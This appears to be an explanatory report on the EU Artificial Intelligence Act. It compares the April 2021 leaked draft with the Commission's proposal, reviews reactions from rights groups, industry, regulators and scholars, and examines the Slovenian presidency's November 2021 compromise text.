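# The EU AI Act proposal and the first reactions to it, April to December 2021

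## The leaked draft and the Commission's proposal, April 2021

The Artificial Intelligence Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the proposal for it on 21 April 2021, and the basic idea has stayed the same since. The law sorts AI systems by the risk of their uses, bans a handful of uses, attaches conditions to a longer list and leaves the rest mostly alone. An earlier version reached the press a week before publication, and the two texts differ more than the short gap would suggest.

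The Act is a regulation, the type of EU law that binds people and firms in every member state without national parliaments first turning it into national law. The Commission drafts such a law, and two other institutions then amend it: the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. The Parliament's briefing, *Artificial intelligence act*, puts the two on an "equal footing", so the law can pass only if both agree on the same text. The Commission's April 2021 proposal was therefore a starting point for negotiation, and the leaked text was a draft of that proposal.

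The Commission prepared for the proposal with a White Paper of 19 February 2020 on how to promote AI while dealing with the risks of some of its uses. The public consultation on the White Paper drew 1,215 contributions, according to the Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). A large majority of respondents thought that existing law had gaps or that the EU needed new law. Euractiv, a Brussels news site on EU policy, covered the proposal from the leak onwards.

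### The leaked draft

Politico was the first to obtain the leaked draft, according to the technology news site Verdict. On 14 April, Heikkilä (2021) reported in Politico's *EU eyes strict rules for artificial intelligence* that the Commission planned to ban some uses of AI and to keep others out of the EU unless they met its standards. Software that scans CVs, assesses creditworthiness, handles asylum applications or helps judges make decisions would count as high-risk. The Commission would welcome systems that streamline manufacturing or model the climate.

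The draft ran to 81 pages, according to Science|Business' *EU considers sweeping new AI rules, with fines if companies don’t comply* (2021), and appears unfinished. In the full text, which a French jurist reposted on hervecausse.info as *Proposition de Reglement UE du 21 avril 2021* (2021), unsettled figures are in square brackets and some clauses are marked "optional". The recitals (the numbered reasons that open an EU law) are followed by a note for the drafters to recheck them once the articles are done.

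Article 4 would have banned four practices:

- (a) manipulating people through the design of a user interface or the way it presents choices, so that they act, form an opinion or take a decision to their own detriment;
- (b) using information or predictions about a person or group to target their vulnerabilities or special circumstances, with the same result;
- (c) indiscriminate surveillance, meaning surveillance of everyone without differentiation, for instance by large-scale tracking of location data or communications;
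- (d) general-purpose social scoring, meaning the large-scale rating of people's trustworthiness from their behaviour in many contexts or their personality, where the score leads to systematic bad treatment in an unrelated context or to treatment out of proportion to what they did.

The second paragraph of the same article made a broad exception to bans (a), (b) and (c). They would not apply where a law authorised the practice, the practice was meant to safeguard public security, and safeguards protected other people's rights. Article 3 defines 36 terms, but not "public security". Even the words limiting the exception to public authorities, or bodies acting on their behalf, were in square brackets.

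Euractiv's report on the leak stressed this exception. The International Institute of Communications' *EU to ban use of indiscriminate use of AI in surveillance* (2021), a short summary of that report dated 15 April, repeats Euractiv's view that the clause opened the way to justifying intrusive AI on security grounds. The draft's text supports this view for the first three bans. The summary is less precise when it mentions a ban on any application that breaches "EU values" or violates human rights, because the draft uses those words only to give the reason for the four specific bans.

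The public security exception did not cover social scoring, because Article 4(2) limited it to points (a) to (c). This reading fits the recitals, where social scoring comes after the exception. Science|Business nevertheless reported that authorities could still carry out both mass surveillance and social scoring for public security.

Facial recognition in public places was a separate matter. The drafters did not ban remote biometric identification. They classed it as high-risk and, in Articles 42 and 43, made its use in publicly accessible places depend on a permit from a data protection authority. Before deciding, the authority would have to publish a summary of the plan for at least 15 working days so that the public could comment, and it would weigh evidence on how accurately the system worked for different groups of people. Several of the tighter limits were only options: use against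 serious crime and terrorism alone, a cap of six hours a day, a cap of 30% of a given local area. (Still earlier drafts had floated a moratorium of three to five years on facial recognition in public places, as Science|Business recalled. By 2021 that idea had gone.)

### Objections before publication

In the week between the leak and the official text, European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital rights groups, and 14 other organisations wrote to Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and Executive Vice-President Margrethe Vestager. EDRi (2021) and the co-signatories welcomed the Commission's readiness to propose prohibitions. Their main complaint was Article 4(2). They argued that an exception for a goal as broad as public security undermines the principle of a prohibition and would end up legitimising or encouraging the prohibited practices. They also worried that member states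 could easily meet the conditions for a permit under Articles 42 and 43, so the permit system might make biometric mass surveillance lawful where existing data protection law prevented it.

The letter also identified gaps in the list of bans, including predictive policing and AI at borders and in migration control. It called for existing data protection authorities, with more money and expertise, to enforce the rules instead of a new European board. It also called for collective redress, so that rights and consumer groups could act against infringements.

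EPIC (2021), a US privacy group, made the same criticism more briefly, calling the draft broadly worded and subject to exceptions. Before the proposal, 116 members of the European Parliament had also written to the Commission about fundamental rights. In a letter of 29 March, von der Leyen assured MEPs that all high-risk AI would face mandatory rules, with stronger measures for uses incompatible with fundamental rights. The EDRi letter opens with a call for her to keep this promise.

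Others had warned against too much regulation. Google had criticised measures in the White Paper as harmful to the sector, and Microsoft had urged the EU to rely on existing laws as far as possible. US Representative Robin Kelly had warned MEPs in March about "over-prescriptive policies".

The order of events can't establish that the changes in the published text were responses to these letters. By EDRi's account, the leaked draft dated from January 2021, so the Commission had about three months to revise it and may have made any given change before outsiders saw the draft. Some of the changes, including some to the bans, also went against what the groups had asked for.

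### What the Commission proposed

The published text has 85 articles, up from 69 in the leaked draft. It defines an AI system as software that is developed with one or more of the techniques in Annex I and that, for objectives set by humans, generates outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings. In the leaked draft, the listed techniques ranged from machine learning to expert systems and Bayesian statistics. The definition is deliberately broad. The Commission would be able to amend the annex as technology changed, but it gave up the power it had in the leaked draft to update the definitions themselves.

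The rules would apply to providers outside the EU if they sold systems there or if people in the EU used their systems' output. Systems for exclusively military purposes stayed out of scope.

The proposal sets most of its rules for AI systems according to their level of risk. Article 5 bans practices that pose an unacceptable risk, and Title III regulates high-risk systems in detail. For systems with low or minimal risk, the Commission proposed little beyond voluntary codes of conduct. Disclosure duties apply to certain systems whatever their level of risk.

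Under the proposal, an AI system can become high-risk by two routes, one of which is through a product. The system must be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or be such a product itself, and those laws must also already require an outside body to check the product before sale. The laws cover products such as machinery, toys, lifts and medical devices. If the product needs no outside check, the AI in it isn't high-risk by this route. Cars and aircraft fall under separate regimes, so the Commission would only have to take the AI requirements into account when it next wrote rules for those sectors.

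The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The list includes grading exams, choosing whom to hire or dismiss, scoring credit and running the supply of water, gas or electricity. Here the intended purpose matters more than the technology. The same model could be high-risk when sold for sorting job applicants and free of these duties when sold for sorting holiday photos. The Commission could later add uses, but only within the eight areas and only if they were at least as dangerous as those already listed. The leaked draft had no such restriction and would have let the Commission add other systems on grounds that included harm to "society at large", provided that they were in use, or about to be, in at least three member states.

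**What providers have to do.** Most of the burden falls on the provider, the body that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Before a high-risk AI system goes on sale, the provider must:

- run a risk management process that continues for the system's whole life;
- train and test the system on data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete";
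- write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs;
- give users instructions that state the system's accuracy and its known risks;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it, override it and stop it;
- make it accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and secure against attack.

The requirement that data be error-free and complete is very strict if read literally. For remote biometric identification, the oversight rule bars users from acting on a match until at least two people have confirmed it. Once a system is on the market, the provider must continue to monitor it, correct or withdraw it if it falls short of the requirements, and keep the documentation for ten years.

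**Conformity assessment.** For most of the Annex III list, the provider checks that its own system meets the requirements. It follows an internal procedure, signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, and registers the system in an EU database. The European Commission defended self-assessment, arguing that the sector is very innovative and that expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to develop. AI in regulated products goes through the checks that product law already requires.

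The explanatory memorandum says that remote biometric identification systems will undergo third-party assessment. But under Article 43, a provider that has applied harmonised standards (technical standards that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) may choose the internal procedure instead. A provider that has not applied them needs a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a member state. The leaked draft also required outside assessment for safety components of water, gas and electricity networks, with a similar exception for firms that followed standards. The proposal moved these components to self-assessment.

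Article 52 of the proposal sets transparency rules for systems that might deceive people. Providers must design chatbots so that people know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. Users of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation must inform the people exposed to it, and anyone who publishes a deep fake must disclose that it is one. There are exceptions for law enforcement and, in the case of deep fakes, for free expression and the arts.

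Each member state would enforce the regulation through one or more authorities, new or existing, which would police the market and impose fines. A European Artificial Intelligence Board, made up of national representatives and the Commission, would coordinate them. The Commission planned to do little centrally and estimated that it would take ten full-time posts, five to support the Board and five for the European Data Protection Supervisor, the watchdog for the EU's own institutions. Most of the regulation would apply 24 months after it entered into force, and systems already on the market by then would be exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design or purpose changed significantly.

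### The bans compared

Allen & Overy's *A proposal for the Regulation of AI offers the first structured approach* (2021), a law firm's client note, said that the proposal "differs substantially" from the leaked version. The difference was clearest in the bans. The proposal still had four, but it dropped the general exception for public security. It also changed what was banned, mostly by narrowing it.

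The leaked draft's ban on manipulation covered interfaces that lead people to act to their detriment. The proposal's ban covers only "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" that materially distort behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, physical or psychological harm. Ordinary dark patterns, such as interface tricks that push people into a subscription, are usually visible, and the harm they cause is financial. They would probably have come under the leaked draft's wording, but they hardly fit the proposal's.

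The leaked draft protected both individuals and groups from AI systems that exploit their vulnerabilities, and it included their "special circumstances". The proposal protects only groups that are vulnerable because of age or disability, and it requires physical or psychological harm. A system that finds people in debt and steers them towards ruinous loans would exploit a special circumstance, but not a vulnerability due to age or disability. The Commission said that data protection, consumer and digital services law could deal with other manipulative practices.

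The Commission's proposal of 21 April dropped the leaked draft's ban on indiscriminate surveillance without adding an equivalent. In its place, the list of banned practices in Article 5 had a much more specific rule on the police use of live biometric identification. The list did not include large-scale tracking through phone location or intercepted messages, which the leaked text had named. The proposal did not outlaw mass surveillance by AI, although early press coverage could easily have given readers the impression that it would.

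The leaked ban on social scoring applied to anyone who scored people, including online. The proposed ban applies only to public authorities and those acting on their behalf. The Council of the European Union's first redraft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), dated 29 November, extended it to private actors. The Commission's proposal is stricter than the leak, however, about what treatment counts. Treatment in an unrelated context no longer has to be "systematic", and treatment that is merely unfavourable or unjustified is now enough.

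*Remote biometric identification.* Here the Commission went from a permit system to a ban with exceptions. Police may not use real-time identification in publicly accessible places unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

1. a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
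3. finding, identifying or prosecuting a perpetrator or suspect of certain serious offences.

The third purpose covers only offences that appear on the list of 32 in the EU's 2002 law on the European arrest warrant and that carry a maximum sentence of at least three years in the member state concerned. An offence on the list with a five-year maximum qualifies even if courts usually impose six months.

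Each use also needs prior authorisation from a judge or an independent administrative authority, although in a justified emergency police may start without it and request it during or after the use. Such use is legal only in member states that pass a law allowing it, and that law may allow fewer purposes than the proposal does. Because these rules concern personal data, the Commission added the treaty article on data protection to the legal basis, which in the leaked draft had been the internal market alone. As a result, Denmark, and in some circumstances Ireland, would not be bound by these rules.

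The proposal is stricter than the leaked draft on live use by police, since the draft's limits on purpose were only options, but it is looser on other uses. The draft's permit system had covered all remote biometric identification in public places, whether or not it was live and whoever ran it. The proposal's ban does not cover a shopping centre that scans its customers, or police who run last week's footage through a database. Both systems would still be high-risk and subject to data protection law, but the proposal dropped the permit and the 15 days of public comment that came with it.

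### The fines and the law today

Both versions cap the top fine at a fixed sum or a share of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

| Firm's turnover | Leaked draft: €20 million or 4% | Proposal: €30 million or 6% |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €20 million (4% is only €4 million) | €30 million (6% is only €6 million) |
| €2 billion | €80 million | €120 million |

In both the leaked draft and the proposal, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once a firm's turnover passes €500 million. Below that, the fixed sum is the cap, and it is a larger share of turnover for smaller firms. For a firm with a turnover of €100 million, the cap rises from 20% of annual turnover in the leaked draft to 30% in the proposal. These are maximum fines, and authorities would have to consider the gravity of the breach and the size of the offender.

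The proposal also changed which breaches drew which fines. In the leaked draft, the top fine applied to banned practices, false information and refusal to cooperate with authorities, while member states were to set the penalty for breaking the high-risk requirements. The proposal reserved the top fine for banned practices and breaches of the data quality rules in Article 10. Other breaches carried fines of up to €20 million or 4%, and misleading the authorities carried fines of up to €10 million or 2%.

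Parliament and Council adopted the law in 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 and raised the maximum fine again. According to *Chapter II*, a page of an independent online guide to the Act, the fine for a banned practice can now reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, which is €140 million for the firm with €2 billion in turnover. The page lists ten prohibitions in Article 5, compared with four in April 2021.

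The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. As of December 2026, the high-risk rules, the longest part of the Commission's 2021 proposal, are law but do not yet apply. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the Annex III uses and a year later for AI in regulated products, but amendments in 2026 moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

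## The first reactions: rights groups, consumers, industry, regulators and scholars

The first reactions came out on 21 April 2021, the day the Commission published its proposal. More followed until the end of November, when 114 civil society organisations issued a joint statement, which Statewatch's *EU: Artificial Intelligence Act must put human rights first* reproduces in full. Hardly anyone asked the Commission to drop the law, and rights groups, consumer groups and industry all accepted that the EU should regulate AI. They disagreed about which uses to ban, who should check the others, who should bear the cost and what people could do when a system treated them badly.

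### Biometric surveillance

The loudest complaint was about facial recognition. In *EU's AI proposal must go further to prevent surveillance and discrimination* (2021), EDRi welcomed the limits on live identification by police but objected that they did not apply to local governments or companies, and that the exceptions would give police loopholes. ARTICLE 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression, added that authorities could still use other biometric systems, for instance in migration control. In Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step*, Patrick Breyer, a Pirate Party member of the European Parliament who sits with the Greens, called the procedural safeguards "a mere smokescreen" and said that the law would bring facial recognition in public spaces to the whole EU, against the will of most of its people.

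The gap that EDRi described does appear in the proposal's recitals, which EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021) reproduces. Recital 23 leaves out every purpose other than law enforcement, and recital 9 leaves out online spaces. Breyer's claim fits the text less well. Live identification by police would need a national law (recital 22), so a parliament that disliked the technology could prevent its use by not passing one. The evidence for his majority is also weaker than it sounds. The YouGov survey covered ten EU countries, and its figure of 55% opposed to facial recognition excludes respondents who took no position.

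ARTICLE 19 thought the proposal would class systems that sort people by sex, age or political orientation as high-risk, which made it sound stricter than it was. The Commission's slides for national officials, Kilian Gross's *AI Act proposal* (2021), put such systems in a lower class, where users only have to tell people about them.

The critics gained official support on 21 June, when the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) published *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021). The opinion called for a ban, in any context, on automated recognition of human features in publicly accessible spaces, including faces, gait, voice and keystrokes.

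The regulators first argued that the intrusion was disproportionate, because a camera system in a railway station has to process the data of everyone who walks past to find a few people. Nobody had worked out how to inform all those people properly, or how they could exercise their rights in time. The regulators also argued that people will be less free to speak, assemble and move around once they can no longer expect to be anonymous in public.

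They also rejected the distinctions in the Commission's ban. They argued that delayed identification can still do harm, because people may stay away from a protest if they expect police to identify them from recordings afterwards. Identification outside law enforcement can be harmful too, since private security firms can intrude as deeply as police. Under the exceptions, they argued, there would almost always be enough suspects at large to justify running the system continuously.

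*EU data watchdogs want ban on AI facial recognition* (2021), a Euractiv report reprinted by European Business Review, noted that the opinion was non-binding. It also carried the Commission's reply that the proposal gave "sufficient protection" and limited such systems to "the strict minimum necessary". In September Gross gave a fuller defence, explaining that the Commission considers live identification especially intrusive because people feel constantly watched and police have little chance to check a match before acting on it.

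That is a good reason for extra limits on live use. It doesn't show that later use is mild enough for the ordinary high-risk rules, and the regulators' protest example suggests it isn't. Their point about continuous use is weaker, because Recital 20 calls for limits in time and space, and a judge who took those limits seriously would not authorise permanent surveillance.

The same mismatch between police and everyone else could also support the opposite conclusion. In a paper on AI and internal security, the Council of the European Union (2021) asked how proportionate it would be to ban police from using the technology when others could use it under exceptions in data protection law.

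Those others would still have faced legal limits, though. Two legal scholars, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), pointed out in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that a company generally needs consent from each person it scans unless a national law permits the scanning, and that consent is nearly impossible to get in a public place. National regulators have sometimes been more flexible. Gross's example of private use outside the proposed ban is Brøndby IF, a Danish football club that scans faces outside its stadium to find barred fans. The club accepted safeguards to secure the Danish data protection authority's approval.

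Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius found two further problems with the police ban. It covers only the use of a system, as Gross's slides confirm, while the other three bans also cover sale. A European firm could therefore sell foreign governments systems that police at home mostly may not use. Their example of such exports is the French firm Idemia, which sold facial recognition to the Shanghai Public Security Bureau. They also asked what counts as the "individual use" that a judge must authorise. It could mean one operation or a whole purpose, such as finding everyone on a list of missing children. Recital 21 requires an "express and specific" authorisation for each use, which supports the narrower reading but does not settle the question.

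### Manipulation, money and social scoring

BEUC, the European consumer organisation, complained in *EU proposal for artificial intelligence law is weak on consumer protection* (2021) that the high-risk rules left out many everyday products and services, such as smart thermostats and risk assessment for health insurance. It also objected that the bans on manipulation covered only physical and psychological harm, so they would not apply to a system that cost people money or discriminated against them economically.

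Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius criticised these two bans. They define manipulation as covertly using someone else's decision-making for your own ends by exploiting a weakness. The proposal also requires that the system causes harm or is likely to, so a firm may manipulate people as long as nobody can show that it hurts them. That is often hard to show, because harm can build up over months without any single serious event. The bans also require intent, but few sellers will admit that they mean to distort behaviour, and a seller can offer a general tool and leave the customer to configure it. Finally, EU law on unfair commercial practices already covers much of the same conduct.

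They also thought the Commission's examples of banned systems "border on the fantastical". One was an inaudible sound in lorry cabs that pushes drivers to drive for longer than is safe.

Gross answered part of this in his September slides. He called the bans "deliberately narrow", to keep them proportionate and avoid hindering innovation. On his reading, harm can be cumulative, and the firm has to intend the distortion but not the harm. His examples were closer to ordinary life: a video game that adapts to each player in real time and keeps people playing until they lose sleep, or a music platform that detects teenagers in a low mood and recommends depressing songs to keep them listening.

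The wording of Article 5 allows this reading, since it doesn't require a single event. But the slides aren't binding on courts, and someone would still have to prove harm that built up slowly. The slides also don't address BEUC's point about money. Dragoş Tudorache, the Romanian MEP who chaired Parliament's special committee on AI, was also unsure about the bans. "Does social media fit the definition of manipulation or not?" he asked in Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation* (2021).

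The EDPB and EDPS wanted the ban on social scoring to cover companies as well as public authorities. Gross defended limiting it to public authorities, arguing that people can't avoid dealing with the state, which has a monopoly on some services. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius had already questioned that limit, arguing that private firms now run delivery, telecommunications and transport, and that exclusion from these can hurt as much as exclusion from a public service. Their argument seems right, at least where one or two firms dominate.

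### Who checks, and who writes the rules

EDRi and BEUC both objected that companies would mostly assess their own high-risk systems. The data protection authorities agreed and wanted outside assessment as the general rule, because nobody yet fully understood the risks. The Commission defended its approach by saying that auditing expertise was scarce. That scarcity is a problem for both sides, because if outsiders can't judge these systems, it isn't obvious that small providers can.

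A bigger question is what firms would assess themselves against. The argument of Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius runs in steps:

1. The law sets broad requirements, for instance on accuracy, robustness and risk. A provider may work out for itself what they demand.
2. If it follows a harmonised standard instead, Article 40 presumes that it complies.
3. A standard is cheaper and safer than a provider's own interpretation, so providers will in practice follow the standards.
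4. The Commission planned to ask two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write them. The proposal names neither.
5. Those bodies would therefore decide much of what the law means, including how much risk is acceptable.

The scholars doubted that the people affected would have much say in the standards. Consumer organisations lack the money to follow standards work closely, most affected communities have no experience of it, and Parliament has no binding veto over the result. A copy of a standard usually costs a few hundred euros. And because EU case law restricts the transfer of rule-making power to private bodies, a court might find the arrangement unlawful.

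Steps 1 and 2 follow from the proposal. Step 3 is a prediction, and Step 4 has an alternative, because Article 41 would let the Commission write "common specifications" itself. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius saw no sign that it wanted to. Industry hoped it wouldn't. DIGITALEUROPE (2021), a trade association for technology companies, said common specifications would be of lower quality and harder to apply.

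Later events support the prediction. Parliament and Council amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), and in recital 2 they gave late standards as one reason for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". The delay would have mattered much less if providers could easily work from the requirements alone.

### The burden on developers

Industry complained about cost and legal uncertainty. In a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the technology lobby group CCIA warned against more red tape. Its vice-president, Christian Borggreen, said that regulation alone would not make the EU a leader in AI. Tudorache imagined being a developer who needs a lawyer just to find out what the law requires. He urged member states to set up regulatory sandboxes, where small firms can test a system with the regulator before selling it.

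DIGITALEUROPE backed the focus on high-risk uses, and even a ban on particularly harmful ones, but thought the definition of AI took in too much ordinary software, such as search and optimisation methods. It said makers of medical devices would face two sets of requirements that did not match. It also argued that the rule that data must be "free of errors and complete" would be almost impossible to meet, because nobody agrees on what complete data are, and developers sometimes train a system on faulty data on purpose so that it copes with faults later.

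Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius read the data rule more mildly, because Recital 44 required only that data meet the standard "sufficiently" and in view of the system's purpose. Their reading is fair, but a careful company would still worry about the stricter wording in the article itself. DIGITALEUROPE's prediction of "extremely high" compliance costs is harder to assess because it gave no figures.

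Industry and rights groups both started from the observation that the proposal put most duties on the provider, although much of the risk depends on what the user does with the system. A month before the proposal, Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, had argued for making the provider responsible. At a Euractiv panel, she compared AI to a car, for which the manufacturer is responsible (Labbate, 2021, *More funding and research*).

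DIGITALEUROPE replied, in effect, that a provider can't foresee every use or know what data a customer will later feed in. The 114 organisations agreed that providers can't assess the full impact in advance. DIGITALEUROPE concluded that companies should be free to divide the duties between them by contract. Such a contract can settle whether the vendor or the bank pays for compliance, but a person whose loan the bank refuses isn't a party to it. The 114 organisations instead wanted the law to require every user of a high-risk system to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it and to publish the result in the EU database.

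The leaked draft went further on human oversight than the published proposal. According to Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, it required that the people overseeing a system be able to disregard its output without fear of negative consequences. The proposal let users decide how to organise human oversight, as long as they followed the provider's instructions.

### The people affected

The proposal contains little about the people AI systems affect, such as a job applicant rejected by a hiring system or a family flagged for fraud by a benefits system. The data protection authorities called this a "blind spot". BEUC wanted consumers to have a right to contest an algorithmic decision, and Kim van Sparrentak, a Green MEP, wanted people to be able to complain to the authorities, so that big platforms would not go unchecked when regulators did nothing.

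The 114 organisations turned these wishes into a list. They asked for:

- a right not to be subject to banned or non-compliant systems;
- a right to an intelligible explanation of decisions that AI helped to make;
- a legal remedy for individuals and groups;
- complaints by public interest organisations, each of which would trigger an investigation.

The same statement called for wider bans, including on emotion recognition, crime prediction by police, and profiling of migrants where it restricts the right to asylum. It also proposed a quick procedure for adding new bans, like the one for adding high-risk uses.

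Gross conceded that affected people had "no explicit right" to complain, but said that market surveillance authorities, the public bodies that would police the law, could take complaints into account, that people could rely on the bans directly in court, and that national liability rules might help. These routes depend on the authority choosing to act or on someone being able to afford to sue. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius pointed to data protection law, where individual complaints have led to important court rulings even when regulators were reluctant to act. They also doubted that the regulators would be able to enforce the law well. The Commission expected enforcement to require between 1 and 25 extra full-time staff per member state, and the authorities would have to look for deep fakes on social networks as well as faulty products.

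### Stricter national laws

The scholars argued that the proposal could end up deregulating much of AI. Its main legal basis was the EU's power to remove barriers in the internal market. When the EU fully harmonises a field under that power, member states must set aside their own stricter rules and let compliant products in.

The effect on national law then depends on how much the regulation covers. Article 1 lays down harmonised rules for the sale and use of all "AI systems", and the definition covers a great deal of software. Nearly all the duties, however, apply to a small group of high-risk systems. For the rest, the EU would require almost nothing, and member states could not add requirements of their own. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that a country might lose the power to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, and that France might have to drop transparency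 rules for algorithms in its public sector.

The recitals largely support them. One aim in Recital 1 is "preventing Member States from imposing restrictions" on the development, marketing and use of AI, unless the regulation explicitly authorises them. But Recital 22 leaves countries free to refuse live identification by police, and Article 29 preserves other national duties on users of high-risk systems. The scholars were also less certain about use than about sale. In a case about tobacco packaging, the EU's Court of Justice had read a law as only partly harmonising its field, which left room for national rules. However, the court could rely on that law's reference to "certain" aspects of packaging, and the AI proposal had no such wording covering its whole scope.

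Tudorache had the opposite fear. He thought that the proposal gave national governments too large a role and might result in 27 national versions, as he believed had happened with the EU's data protection law. DIGITALEUROPE also worried that national authorities would diverge. The opposing fears are compatible, because the law could stop national parliaments from passing stricter rules and still leave national authorities to interpret and enforce the common rules differently.

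### What became of the demands

The 2024 Act met several of the demands, usually in a reduced form.

Article 27 now requires *rights impact assessments* from public bodies, private bodies that provide public services, and those who use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance, according to Springlex's *Article 27 Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems* (2024). An ordinary company that uses AI to screen job applicants has no such duty. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), from the Spanish consumer confederation CECU, still criticised the limited scope and weak procedural safeguards. The duty is part of the high-risk rules, which don't apply yet.

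The demand for a right to complain was met more fully. Article 85 (Springlex, *Article 85 Right to lodge a complaint with a market surveillance authority*, 2024) lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the authority. The 114 organisations had wanted every complaint to lead to an investigation, but the article only requires the authority to take complaints into account. The Act also contains a right to an explanation, and under a recital reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, users of high-risk systems should inform people about that right.

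Article 5 bans emotion recognition at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It remains legal in other settings, although the data protection authorities had wanted to allow it only for purposes such as health and research.

The critics gained least on police biometrics. Article 5 still lets police identify people live, but only for listed purposes, with authorisation and under a national law. Identification from recordings is classed as high-risk but is not banned.

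BEUC got more than it might have expected. The bans on manipulation now refer to "significant harm" instead of physical or psychological harm, and they protect people in a vulnerable social or economic situation as well as the young, the old and the disabled. Industry got a softer data rule, under which data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". The EU never adopted the quick procedure for new bans, so in 2026 Parliament and Council had to pass an amending regulation to outlaw AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

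## The Slovenian presidency's first compromise text, November 2021

The Council has working parties, groups of national officials who specialise in a subject, examine proposals in detail. Its working party on telecommunications, with officials from all 27 member states, went through the AI Act proposal article by article. The country that holds the Council presidency runs the discussions and writes the redrafts. Portugal held the presidency until the end of June 2021, and Slovenia, which held it for the rest of the year, produced the first redraft.

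### How the text came about

Under the Slovenian presidency, the working party met eight times between 6 July and 16 November. According to the presidency's progress report of 22 November, the Commission presented the whole regulation at these meetings and the delegations gave their preliminary views.

A separate online workshop on law enforcement took place on 30 September. Interior and justice ministers had discussed the proposal informally in July, and the workshop brought interior and justice experts together with the telecoms experts. They discussed the definition of AI, the law's likely effect on procedures, costs and the supply of products, and police use of real-time remote biometric identification.

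On 5 October the presidency asked the delegations for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 member states replied. (The compromise text dates the request to 12 October.) Telecoms ministers held a half-day video meeting on 15 October about the AI proposal alone. They supported one law for all sectors, but wanted more work on its scope and definitions, on requirements that firms could technically meet, and on the burden for small companies.

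The compromise text is dated 29 November. The presidency presented it to the working party the next day, and telecoms ministers took stock of it on 3 December, which left no time to negotiate it. The text covers only Articles 1 to 7 and the first three annexes, with a few related changes elsewhere. The presidency had run out of time for Articles 8 to 22, which include all the requirements for high-risk systems.

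A presidency writes a compromise text to find out what the member states can accept, and they remain free to reject any of it. The November text was therefore not an agreed Council position, though titles such as that of the law firm McCann FitzGerald's note, *Council Publishes Proposed Amendments to Draft AI Regulation*, can suggest that it was. The Council adopted its position only on 6 December 2022, according to its *Timeline artificial intelligence*.

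The internet industry association eco summarised Euractiv's and Politico Pro's coverage of the text in its weekly digest, *Highlights from the Past Week*, without saying which details came from which outlet. The digest highlights the ban on social scoring by private companies, the exclusion of national security and research, and the additional exceptions for police, all of which match the text. It is less reliable on the new definition of AI, describing a condition about input data as one about data "that requires human or automated intervention".

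### A narrower scope

The Commission had defined AI by its techniques and its outputs. The presidency put a further condition in the middle. An AI system would have to:

1. receive data or other inputs from machines or people;
2. infer how to achieve objectives that humans have defined, by learning, reasoning or modelling with a technique from Annex I;
3. generate content, predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence its surroundings.

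The presidency wanted to exclude "more traditional software systems" that people don't normally think of as AI. A spam filter that has learned from examples makes inferences, but a payroll program that multiplies hours by an hourly wage doesn't, because a programmer has written down every step. Classifying the cases in between is harder and depends largely on what counts as "modelling". A program that fits a trend line to last year's sales is arguably modelling, and Annex I included statistical methods.

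The presidency said in the progress report that it had also refined the list in Annex I, but McCann FitzGerald found the list unchanged in the compromise text. If the firm was right, the new definition excluded less than the presidency suggested, and the trade association DIGITALEUROPE still had grounds for its complaint about search and optimisation methods, which remained on the list.

The presidency also added exemptions for national security and research. The new Article 2(3) extends the military exemption to systems "developed or used exclusively" for national security. Systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research would be exempt, along with their output. Other research and development would be exempt until it led to a system going on the market or into service. A laboratory's experimental lie detector would therefore be exempt, but ordinary AI software that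 the laboratory bought for its work would not.

### Social scoring by companies

The compromise text extends the ban on social scoring from public authorities to everyone. *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* (Malgieri and Tiani, 2021), a commentary for the university research centre Brussels Privacy Hub, points out that the text also drops the requirement that the score measure "trustworthiness". Any evaluation or classification of people could now fall under the ban if it met the other conditions.

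Take an online shop that uses AI to give each customer a trust score, based on two years of returns, complaints and messages to staff. Under the Commission's proposal the ban could not apply, whatever the shop did with the score, because the shop isn't a public authority and doesn't act for one. Under the Slovenian text it could apply, but only if the following were also true:

- The score covers a certain period and rests on social behaviour or on known or predicted personal characteristics. Two years of complaints and messages would probably qualify.
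- The score leads to bad treatment of one of two kinds. Either the treatment happens in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or it is unjustified or disproportionate to what the person did.

If the shop requires advance payment from customers who have repeatedly failed to pay, the ban probably does not apply, since the treatment fits both the context and the behaviour. If it sells the scores to landlords, who then turn people away, the ban could apply because the context is unrelated. Permanently closing an account over one late return might be disproportionate.

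Recital 17 adds that the ban should not affect lawful evaluation for a specific purpose. The trade publication ActuIA thought the wider ban might affect lenders, because they set interest rates according to how likely borrowers are to repay. That seems unlikely for ordinary credit scoring, since the compromise text keeps it on the high-risk list, which would make little sense if it were banned.

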